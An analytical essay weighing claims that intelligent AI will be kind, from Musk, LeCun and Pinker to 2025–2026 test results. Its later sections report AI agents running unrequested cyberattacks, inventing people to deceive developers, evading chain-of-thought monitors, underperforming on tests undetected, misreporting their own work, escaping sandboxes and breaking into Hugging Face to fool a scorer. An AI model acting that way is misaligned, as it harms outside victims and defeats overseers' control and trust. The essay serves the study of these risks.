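Keeping billions of people in comfort may also be an inefficient way to study them. Alexander suggests that the machine could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and simulate the rest, using models as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity if those took fewer resources. After a thousand years it might prefer intelligent lizards. It also might not be curious about the same things as people. If fingerprints were the least predictable thing about people, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and lose interest in everything else.

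These deliberately silly examples show a weakness in Musk's comparison. He compared people with asteroids, but a superintelligence would compare them with everything else it could make from the same matter. Its curiosity would protect people only if it found free human beings more interesting than all the alternatives, including human specimens, and continued to do so. The objection has less force against a machine that also cares about things other than satisfying its curiosity. Alexander thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for keeping people safe.

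His other objection is that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Suppose xAI's engineers reward an AI for behaviour that seems curious and penalise it for behaviour that seems incurious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity they can devise. The engineers still do not know what its goals are, because several different goals could have produced the same behaviour.

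| What the AI may have learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| To know the position of every atom in the solar system | Destroy the solar system, since it can be certain about empty space |
| To understand the things that already exist | Forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters |
| To find whatever is most complex by a mathematical measure | Replace people with random noise, which scores higher |

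Yudkowsky's machine that covered the universe with smiley faces went wrong in the same way. Alexander says that every AI company has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. An AI that follows orders is useful for office work now, so its makers can find faults in ordinary use long before it becomes superintelligent. The makers of a maximally curious AI would have fewer chances to do this. Musk could also order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he would not have that control over an AI whose basic goal was curiosity.

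Obedience is not obviously easier to instil than curiosity, and Alexander only hopes that practice with weaker systems will help. An obedient machine is also only as good as the person giving the orders. Alexander answers that many people would have their own AIs, which would leave the world with competing powers, as it is today.

His more distant hope comes closer to the benevolence claim. He would like AI to become a superintelligent moral reasoner that could notice contradictions in people's principles, as some people eventually noticed that slavery contradicted theirs. But he says engineers would first have to seed it with some good principles, so he is not relying on intelligence alone.

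Musk had also worried that teaching a machine to be good teaches it how to be bad, so that a small disturbance could turn it bad. Alexander doubted this because, he wrote, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it then refused to say anything nice about Hitler.

Two years later xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted attacks on Jews on Musk's social network and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company had to remove the posts. One chatbot's posts are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they fit Alexander's point about training, since xAI presumably did not mean to build a chatbot that would write them. Musk presented the next version, Grok 4, the following day. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk called it the smartest AI in the world and asked whether such intelligence would be bad or good for humanity. Musk thought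 it would most likely be good, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it. This is a rather resigned forecast and does not amount to any of the three claims.

### Staff who are smarter than the boss

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered a simpler reassurance in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive and evolution never prepared it to fight for survival, so it can no more want to kill you than your toaster can. This is the most extreme form of the no-dominance claim, since it denies that machines have any goals, whereas Pinker had said that their goals come from outside their intelligence.

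A chess program will take an undefended queen whether or not it wants to win. The argument for instrumental convergence requires only a system that reliably picks actions that lead to some result, whether or not the system is alive. Andreessen also predicted that infinitely patient and sympathetic AI would make the world a warmer place. This is closer to the benevolence claim, but companies would design that patience into a product, and it is hard to see how a machine that wants nothing could be more than outwardly sympathetic.

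LeCun, now chief AI scientist at Meta (formerly Facebook), had no doubt that AI systems would one day surpass people in every field. Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* collects posts in which he asked why this should threaten anybody. He wrote that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are, and that most people have no problem leading such a group.

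He added that humans are a social species and that evolution gave them drives for dominance and submission, while AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit". In another post, summarised in The Decoder's *Apex species*, he wrote that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Even among people, he said, the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He concluded that humans would remain the "apex species" and would set the goals of machines that worked for them like brilliant but unassuming staff.

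LeCun claimed here both that intelligence brings no urge to dominate (the no-dominance claim) and that engineers will build in submission (the safeguards claim). In 2019 he and Zador had relied on the first claim, arguing that machines had never evolved a drive to dominate. A built-in drive to submit is a better defence, because a machine without a drive to dominate might still take power as a means to another goal. But LeCun did not explain in these posts how engineers would create such a drive. If they reward a neural network for submissive behaviour, they face Alexander's difficulty, that the same behaviour could come from a wish to obey or from some other goal that obedience serves for the time being.

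Many of the replies that Dupré reports were about politics. One critic said that people had used this kind of pseudoscience to justify slavery and segregation. LeCun answered that he did not believe in any "natural hierarchical structure", and that hierarchies are not preordained just because they exist in human societies. Dupré thought LeCun had contradicted himself. LeCun may have meant that people are born with the drives but not with a place in the hierarchy, which would be consistent, though it is not what he first wrote. This dispute about human beings did not address his conclusion about machines.

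A former chief executive of several companies made a better objection. He said that he had never wanted to dominate anyone, only to do a good job and deliver what he had promised the shareholders. He thought most people who seek money and power do so largely for the sake of something else. An executive who has promised to double sales will try to get control of the budget, hire loyal managers and perhaps buy a competitor, and he need not enjoy giving orders to do any of this. The example damages LeCun's argument because LeCun himself had argued from companies. He is right that the cleverest employee often doesn't want to run the firm, but such an employee may still end up running it if that is the only way to get the work done.

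Executives who seek control for the sake of a job usually seek a limited amount, stay more or less within the law and leave when the board dismisses them. LeCun could give this answer, and Thorstad later made the same point about not robbing banks. But executives accept these limits partly because they care about other people and partly because courts and police would stop them otherwise. A machine might not care about people, and its supervisors might not be able to stop it if it were far more capable than they were.

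Another possible defence would be to make submission to humans a machine's overriding goal, so that no task would give it a reason to take over. Such a machine would be excellent to have, but designers would still face the problem of the locked kitchen door, and they would have to train the system so that it really had this goal.

The comparison with staff also leaves out much of what makes clever staff manageable. An adviser needs a salary, gets tired, can't copy himself and has colleagues of similar ability who would notice a plot. Leaders have never had to manage an adviser who was better than everyone else at everything. LeCun also said engineers would not design AI to compete with people for resources. But data centres already need land, electricity and water that people could use for something else, even though nobody designed them to compete.

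According to The Decoder, LeCun thought humans would stay in charge because they want to dominate. But a strong urge to dominate does not keep a species in charge when it shares the planet with a more capable one. Chimpanzees compete fiercely for rank, yet they live in zoos and shrinking forests because people pushed them aside, without having set out to rule them.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun argued his case before a sold-out hall in Toronto with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. They debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", as given in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

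As in his posts, LeCun argued both that intelligence does not go with dominance and that engineers would make AI docile. He said nobody would be stupid enough to build a superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and he put the risk on a par with that of an asteroid wiping people out. He and Mitchell agreed on little else. LeCun expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below the human level for a long time. She also argued that AI had no will of its own and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms it was already causing.

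Mitchell also argued that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted. No one on the stage came closer to the benevolence claim. But understanding what others want does not guarantee acting on it. Farmers, for example, understand fairly well what pigs want and still send them to slaughter. Pinker's joke about the robot that shoots the light has the same gap.

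Bengio and Tegmark did not claim to know that disaster was coming. Tegmark asked for humility, saying that nobody could rule out a machine escaping human control. Bengio said he had thought superintelligence was far off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and that it might now be five to twenty years away. He also stressed that malicious people could misuse AI. This risk remains even if the no-dominance claim is true, because a machine with no ambitions can still serve an ambitious person. LeCun answered that the good side would have better AI. He may be right, but that depends on who is ahead and whether defence is easier than attack, not on the machine's psychology.

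Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. Reports of the shift towards LeCun and Mitchell range from four to six percentage points. They won because the rules reward the side that gains support, but more than 60 per cent still backed the motion. One commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* wondered whether the change was within the margin of error, particularly as some people might not have bothered to vote by email. The vote at best measures how persuasive the speakers were that evening.

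Bengio returned to these arguments in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He answered the benevolence claim, that superintelligent machines will be kind, by saying that nobody knows how to guarantee it. A system trained with rewards might learn to seize control of them, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. This argument assumes that the system ends up pursuing reward itself, which need not happen. Some people instead trust companies to build only well-behaved AI, a version of the safeguards claim. Bengio replied that what is profitable for a company can differ from what is safe for everyone else. This reply requires no assumption about machines, and Facebook's objectives had already come up as an example in his exchange with LeCun.

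### Pinker on superintelligence

Pinker still held in these years that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, but he put more effort into arguing that superintelligence is a confused idea. If he was right about that, it would hardly matter whether a superintelligence would be kind.

Pinker set out the argument in an essay that Aaronson posted online with a reply, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Legg and Hutter could have accepted nearly all of that definition, but Pinker drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a clever strategy for winning a basketball game is a stupid one for losing it. There would be no all-powerful general intelligence, "just better and better gadgets".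 He had already mocked the idea of intelligence as a "wish-granting potion" in the 2018 extract in Popular Science, but the definition and the argument from it went well beyond his Edge essay.

Aaronson admitted that he had no good definition of superintelligence and instead described a computer simulating Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed, along with similar simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself. He argued that these minds would soon be the dominant intellectual force on earth, whatever people called them.

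Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The great logician Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker told these stories to show that brilliance is not a general power that one can turn up like a dial. They are more direct evidence against the benevolence claim, because Russell's intelligence and deep concern for peace did not keep him from proposing nuclear blackmail.

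Pinker also argued that raw speed achieves less than people think, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If every extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten symbols longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson answered that this changed the example, because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the possibilities and could do a thousand years of work in every calendar year.

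Pinker's argument about experiments was stronger. Faster thinking does not make particle accelerators or clinical trials run faster, so, in his words, "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles its speed. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could master the physical world in an afternoon. It is less reassuring about a machine that tries to persuade people, move money or break into computers, because it can try those things quickly and learn from the results.

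The second exchange was about IQ. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends general intelligence as a statistical measure of differences between people, and asked why it shouldn't be extended beyond the human range. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared the measure to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems, he said, but no engineer could design a supercar by extending the rating. He also likened superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people can imagine but will never encounter.

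Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device that plays music, keeps a calendar, orders food and does difficult sums, and who asks what benefit there could be in bundling such different abilities. The sceptic would have been wrong about the result, though right that it would be difficult to achieve. Aaronson also noted that the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had limited the human brain, so there was no reason to think it close to the physical maximum. He said people can regard smartphones as mere tools because people still do so many things better. He asked whether a tool that did everything important better than people would still be just a tool.

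Events since then have mostly supported Aaronson. In 2022 Pinker wrote that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. Within a year, a New York lawyer had filed a brief written with ChatGPT's help that cited court cases that did not exist. General-purpose systems now do these jobs, often well. Pinker could still argue that these systems are collections of particular mechanisms with particular weaknesses. But he had also doubted that anyone would find a benefit in bundling many abilities together, and the companies that sell these systems did find one.

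In 2023 the political writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker, following Hanania's article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments about IQ tests had primed people to place species and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Pinker asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone, or pursue any single goal obsessively. Only a "hypothetical clueless engineer", he wrote, would think it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. That remark combines the no-dominance claim with the safeguards claim. It does not address power as a means to other goals, as readers soon pointed out.

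One reader took up Pinker's example of the ground-fault interrupter, a device that cuts off the current before a faulty appliance can electrocute somebody. Pinker treats it as the kind of precaution that engineers naturally take. American electrical codes began to require it in homes only in the 1970s, after people had used electricity for generations and some had died from it. The device supports his view that engineers learn to make things safe, but it also shows that this can take a long time.

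In *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, a December 2023 Quillette interview, Pinker gave the no-dominance claim its neatest wording so far: "motivation is independent of calculation". He said a system will pursue the goals that people program into it, which need not include staying in power or even staying alive. He also complained that people who fear the paperclip maximiser never multiply out the improbabilities. The scenario, he said, needs an AI that can solve any problem and controls the planet down to the last molecule.

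Multiplying is right for a chain of necessary steps, but these two are not necessary. To do terrible harm, a machine would need only to be capable enough to defeat the people who tried to stop it. That takes far less than omnipotence, and armies have done it without complete knowledge of the physical world.

Pinker also said that a machine that destroyed humanity to make paperclips would be "artificially stupid", because intelligence means satisfying many goals at once. He had said much the same in 2018, and the old answer still applies, that the machine would be just as dangerous whether or not it met his definition of intelligence. This time, however, he conceded that a neural network trained to achieve a single goal might well show this kind of stupidity, and that nobody can make sense of such a network by looking at its billions of connections. He called the method a fad and expected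 more plausible systems to combine neural networks with explicit goals and constraints, as his former student Gary Marcus recommends, so that people could look inside them and tell them what not to do.

In 2015 Pinker thought the common sense engineers apply to table saws would be enough to keep AI safe, but by 2023 he was relying on a design he admitted was out of fashion. Companies have since trained their systems to balance many aims instead of one, which counts in his favour. But they still build them from very large neural networks, and Pinker himself says no one can tell what such a network's goals are by inspecting it.

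## 2025 and 2026: whether more capable systems behave better

Researchers have to judge large neural networks by their behavior, and by 2025 they had dozens of language models of very different ability to compare. This let them start to test the looser version of the benevolence claim, that smarter machines will mostly turn out kinder.

A good test would give models of increasing capability the same tasks, arranged so that each model could do better by behaving badly, and count how often it did. The models would have to be unaware of the test. They would also need the same amount of safety training, which companies add to make a model refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions. In practice a company has good reason to put more safety work into its more capable models, since they could do more damage, and this can make intelligence look kinder than it is. Suppose conduct gets a score,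 and higher is better:

Observed improvement per step in capability = *a* + (*b* × *k*)

Here *a* is the effect of intelligence itself, *b* is the effect of one unit of safety training, and *k* is the number of units the company adds with each step. Suppose *b* is 2 and *k* is 3. If intelligence has no effect, the score rises by 6 with each step. Even if intelligence worsens conduct by 4 points a step, the score rises by 2.

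### Whom the car should spare

The most systematic evidence for the benevolence claim comes from scenarios in which a driverless car cannot avoid an accident. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, used these scenarios to collect 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants chose who would die, for example an elderly man crossing legally or a young passenger and her dog.

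bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put dilemmas of this kind to 52 models, with up to 50,000 scenarios for each. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". From the answers they calculated how strongly each of nine features, such as age, species and the size of the group, affected the choice. A score of 0.6 for species means that being human instead of a pet raises a character's chance of survival by 60 percentage points on average. They then measured the distance between the model's nine scores (*m*) and the human averages (*h*):

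D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model that matched people exactly would have a distance of zero. The median distance was 1.2 for open models, whose sizes are public, and 0.9 for commercial models. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) also had a median of 0.9. The rank correlation between an open model's size and its distance was −0.54, where −1 would mean that every larger model was closer to people than every smaller one.

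Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion parameters to an estimated 1,000 billion. The correlation was stronger, at −0.73, and the distance fell with size *S* roughly as:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the small ones. By Takemoto's fitted figures, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30 per cent in a model with one billion parameters and by about 9 per cent in one with a hundred billion.

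Defenders of the benevolence claim can fairly cite this. Few companies are likely to have trained their models specifically to answer questions about runaway cars, yet the larger models' answers were closer to people's and differed less from one another. Takemoto suggests that the larger models may be converging on a common moral profile, or may just be more consistent. A moral realist who expects clever minds to discover the same moral truths would predict convergence, but so would anyone who knew that companies train their models on much of the same text.

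Takemoto doubts that the models had memorised the answers, because he generated the scenarios by combining features in a vast number of ways. But a model would not need to have memorised any scenario if it had memorised the experiment's main findings, which appeared in *Nature* in 2018 and got a lot of press coverage. A larger model may simply have memorised more of the text about them.

### Size is not the same as intelligence

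The benevolence claim is about intelligence, but these studies mostly measure size. Over the same years, engineers got much better at making small models capable. If greater ability improved moral judgement, newer models should match people's judgements better than older models of the same size. Takemoto found that release date made no detectable difference after he allowed for size. He warns that 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so he could have missed a gradual improvement.

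The earlier study found the same thing by comparing successive versions of models. The distance for Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then to 2.0 over two updates. For Meta's model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 0.8 in Llama 3 to 1.6 in Llama 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the smallest distance of all, between 0.6 and 0.8, while the newer GPT-4o had a distance of 0.9 to 1.0. The benefit of reasoning at length is evidence on the other side, because such reasoning also makes models better at most hard problems.

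Even GPT-4 did not judge quite as people do. These are some of its scores:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| The larger group | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| People who obey the law | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The gaps in the table amount to a distance of about 0.8. In every row but the last, GPT-4 had the same preference as people, but a much stronger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes larger models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic, while people's are more graded. A person who would usually save the larger group may hesitate if the smaller one is made up of children, so it is hard to call a model morally better for choosing the larger group almost every time.

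Being closer to the average person is also different from being good. On average, participants preferred to save the fit over the overweight and people of high social status over those of low status. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tended to make the opposite choice on both, and those two differences account for more than half of its squared distance from the human average. Many people would say that a car should ignore its victims' weight and income, but a model that did so would also score worse.

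### Good answers and good conduct

The car experiments measure moral competence. A model that picks "Case 1" loses nothing by choosing the humane answer, and a paperclip maximiser clever enough to predict what people approve of could get a perfect score. Researchers who want evidence of moral motivation have to look at what a model does when a decent action conflicts with its task.

Other research on moral judgement has the same limitation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and in which people rated models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also cites work on "moral hypocrisy", in which a model endorses a principle in the abstract but judges a concrete case differently, and on models that change their moral justifications to suit the questioner's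 apparent identity. People do both too, but telling questioners what they want to hear is again a sign of competence.

A 2025 experiment found that engineers could quite easily separate a system's competence from its conduct. This weakens Peter Railton's suggestion that moral sensitivity and general learning have a common source.

### Training a model to write bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a few selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

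The comparison groups make it unlikely that the extra training had simply damaged the model. The researchers trained another copy on secure code, and it stayed well behaved. They trained a third copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it in order to teach a security class. That copy hardly misbehaved either, so the cause was not learning to write insecure code but learning from examples in which the assistant deceived somebody.

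This result is evidence against an automatic link between capability and good conduct. Training on a few thousand examples, a tiny addition to what GPT-4o had already learned, changed how it treated people, and the change did not require it to lose its intelligence. The orthogonality thesis implies that this is possible, though a model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time is still far from having a settled evil goal.

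A later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), looks at why the damage spreads. It stresses that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model may go badly wrong on one question and hardly at all on another. The researchers could partly predict which questions would go wrong from the network's internal activity on those questions before the bad training. They also tried different training schedules, looking for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and didn't find a convincing one. So the narrow lesson seems to draw on something already present in the model, presumably from the human writing it was trained on.

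The same results also support a more hopeful reading. If a model's bad habits tend to come together, its good habits may too, and training it to be honest about code might make it more considerate in general. The model seems to have learned from people that somebody who hides a security hole is probably unpleasant in other ways. An optimist could say that such a model's values, unlike the paperclip maximiser's, are tied to everything else it knows, and that engineers have a good starting point. I find this fairly persuasive about today's models, but it makes their character depend on what engineers train them to do, and a little bad training can change their behaviour as broadly as a little good training.

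### Two tests of the same models

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test in which models had plenty of opportunity to misbehave. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a security exercise in a simulation that included an imitation of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise, and nobody had asked for the attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

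Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the exercise expressly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the separate filters that normally block this kind of activity, so the figures are for the model without one of its main safeguards.

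Part of the increase may reflect skill. A completed attack requires a model to try and to succeed:

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Astra and Sol could have produced the published figures even if they were equally willing to try. If both tried in 40 per cent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in about 16 per cent, the results would almost exactly match those figures. Astra is certainly more skilful. On another AISI test, a hardened imitation of a company network, Astra got in on every completed run while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

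AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that it also attempted attacks more often, although some of the steps, such as creating a convincing false identity, take skill as well. Either way, the result fits poorly with the benevolence claim, which implies that models should attempt fewer attacks as they become more capable. In the example above, Astra's attempts would have had to fall by more than three quarters just to keep the number of completed attacks the same.

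OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite about the same two models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra never did. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside testers, but adds that the system card described them.

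| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the hardened network (AISI) | no runs | every completed run |
| Completed an unrequested attack in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Serious flags on simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | – | about half as many as Sol |

Both sets of results could be right. AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure, whereas most of OpenAI's coding tasks were presumably routine. A model may behave better in ordinary work and worse in an unusual situation that rewards deception. The strength of the evidence from a score of zero also depends on the number of runs. A model that never fails in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish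 reliability.

OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so if the flags relied on that reasoning, they may have fallen partly because Astra revealed less. This probably can't explain the difference between 48 per cent and zero, which is based on what the models did.

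Even if OpenAI's ranking is correct for most purposes, the company attributes the improvement to deliberate changes, including changes to the composition of the training data and to how it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. In the formula at the start of this section, the improvement from these changes is *b* × *k*. It supports the safeguards claim but provides very little evidence about what greater intelligence would have done by itself.

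### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's next model behaved worse even by the company's own measurements. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It would carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

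Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. This improvement could be connected to the safety concerns, because a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. That would be a milder form of the problem Russell illustrates with his coffee robot.

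One cancelled model can't establish a general rule, and OpenAI's decision also supports the safeguards claim, because the company found the fault before release and acted on it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI evidently thought the fault lay in something further training could change, not in the model's intelligence.

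In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The new model was clearly more capable. It typically broke into AISI's hardened network in 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 per cent of the price.

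So a large gain in skill came with roughly the same conduct and somewhat less candour. Neither the view that intelligence improves conduct nor the view that it worsens conduct readily explains why most of the scores held steady, though safety training could again be the reason. Mowshowitz thinks steady scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the dangers grow with capability and the tests become more misleading.

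### Models that notice the test

His worry about misleading tests has some support in the system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A model that knows it is in a test may behave better. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 20 per cent of real tasks and 20 per cent of the tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If the weaker model recognises 10 per cent of tests and the stronger one recognises 60 per cent, the weaker model will misbehave in 18 per cent of all tests and the stronger one in 8 per cent, even though they behave equally badly in real tasks.

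Weaker model: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent

Stronger model: 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent

The tests would show misbehaviour falling by more than half as capability rose, although behaviour outside the laboratory had not changed. This would be false evidence for the benevolence claim, and the error would grow with each generation of models.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its results. If Astra had worked out that the developers it deceived did not exist, it may have attacked more freely than it would attack real people, just as an honest person may rob banks in a computer game. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

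Researchers can find signs of awareness in the chain of thought only if the model writes its suspicions down. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. This does not show that it tends to do so unprompted, but the ability makes a clean test record harder to interpret. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring.

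Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing models before safety training, or by giving models of different sizes the same safety training. Takemoto mostly had to avoid base models because they often answer conversational questions unreliably, and few people outside the companies have access to the largest ones. Researchers can also look at what agents do when they reach other people's real computers, as OpenAI's agents did at the software-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026.

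## 2026: the dispute after AI agents broke into real systems

The July break-in began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI gave exercises from a collection called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, which were copies of models that could act on a computer. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them away from the internet and from one another.

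About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another anyway, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files left in less than a week. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

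### What the agents were after

Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

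(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote in their chains of thought that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn how to fool the scorer from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, this seems to have mattered more to the agents than finding answers.

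OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, as Fortune (2026) did in July. But the company agrees that in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong, since OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got its flag, and so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The intrusion was serious even though the agents' motive was petty. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems right, but it did little to reassure Hugging Face.

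### LeCun's reading

In February, five months before the attack, LeCun had repeated his claim that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. By then he had left Meta and was running AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. At the Synapse India Conclave, the journalist Shoma Chaudhury asked him whether a future superintelligence might dominate the world. He answered that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", and that "of course" nobody will do so.

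In 2023 he had promised that engineers would hardwire a drive to submit. At the conclave he relied instead on their leaving out a drive to dominate. The agents in July are a fair test of that approach. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI had not built in a drive to dominate, and the agents wrote about the scorer, yet they still broke into another company's computers.

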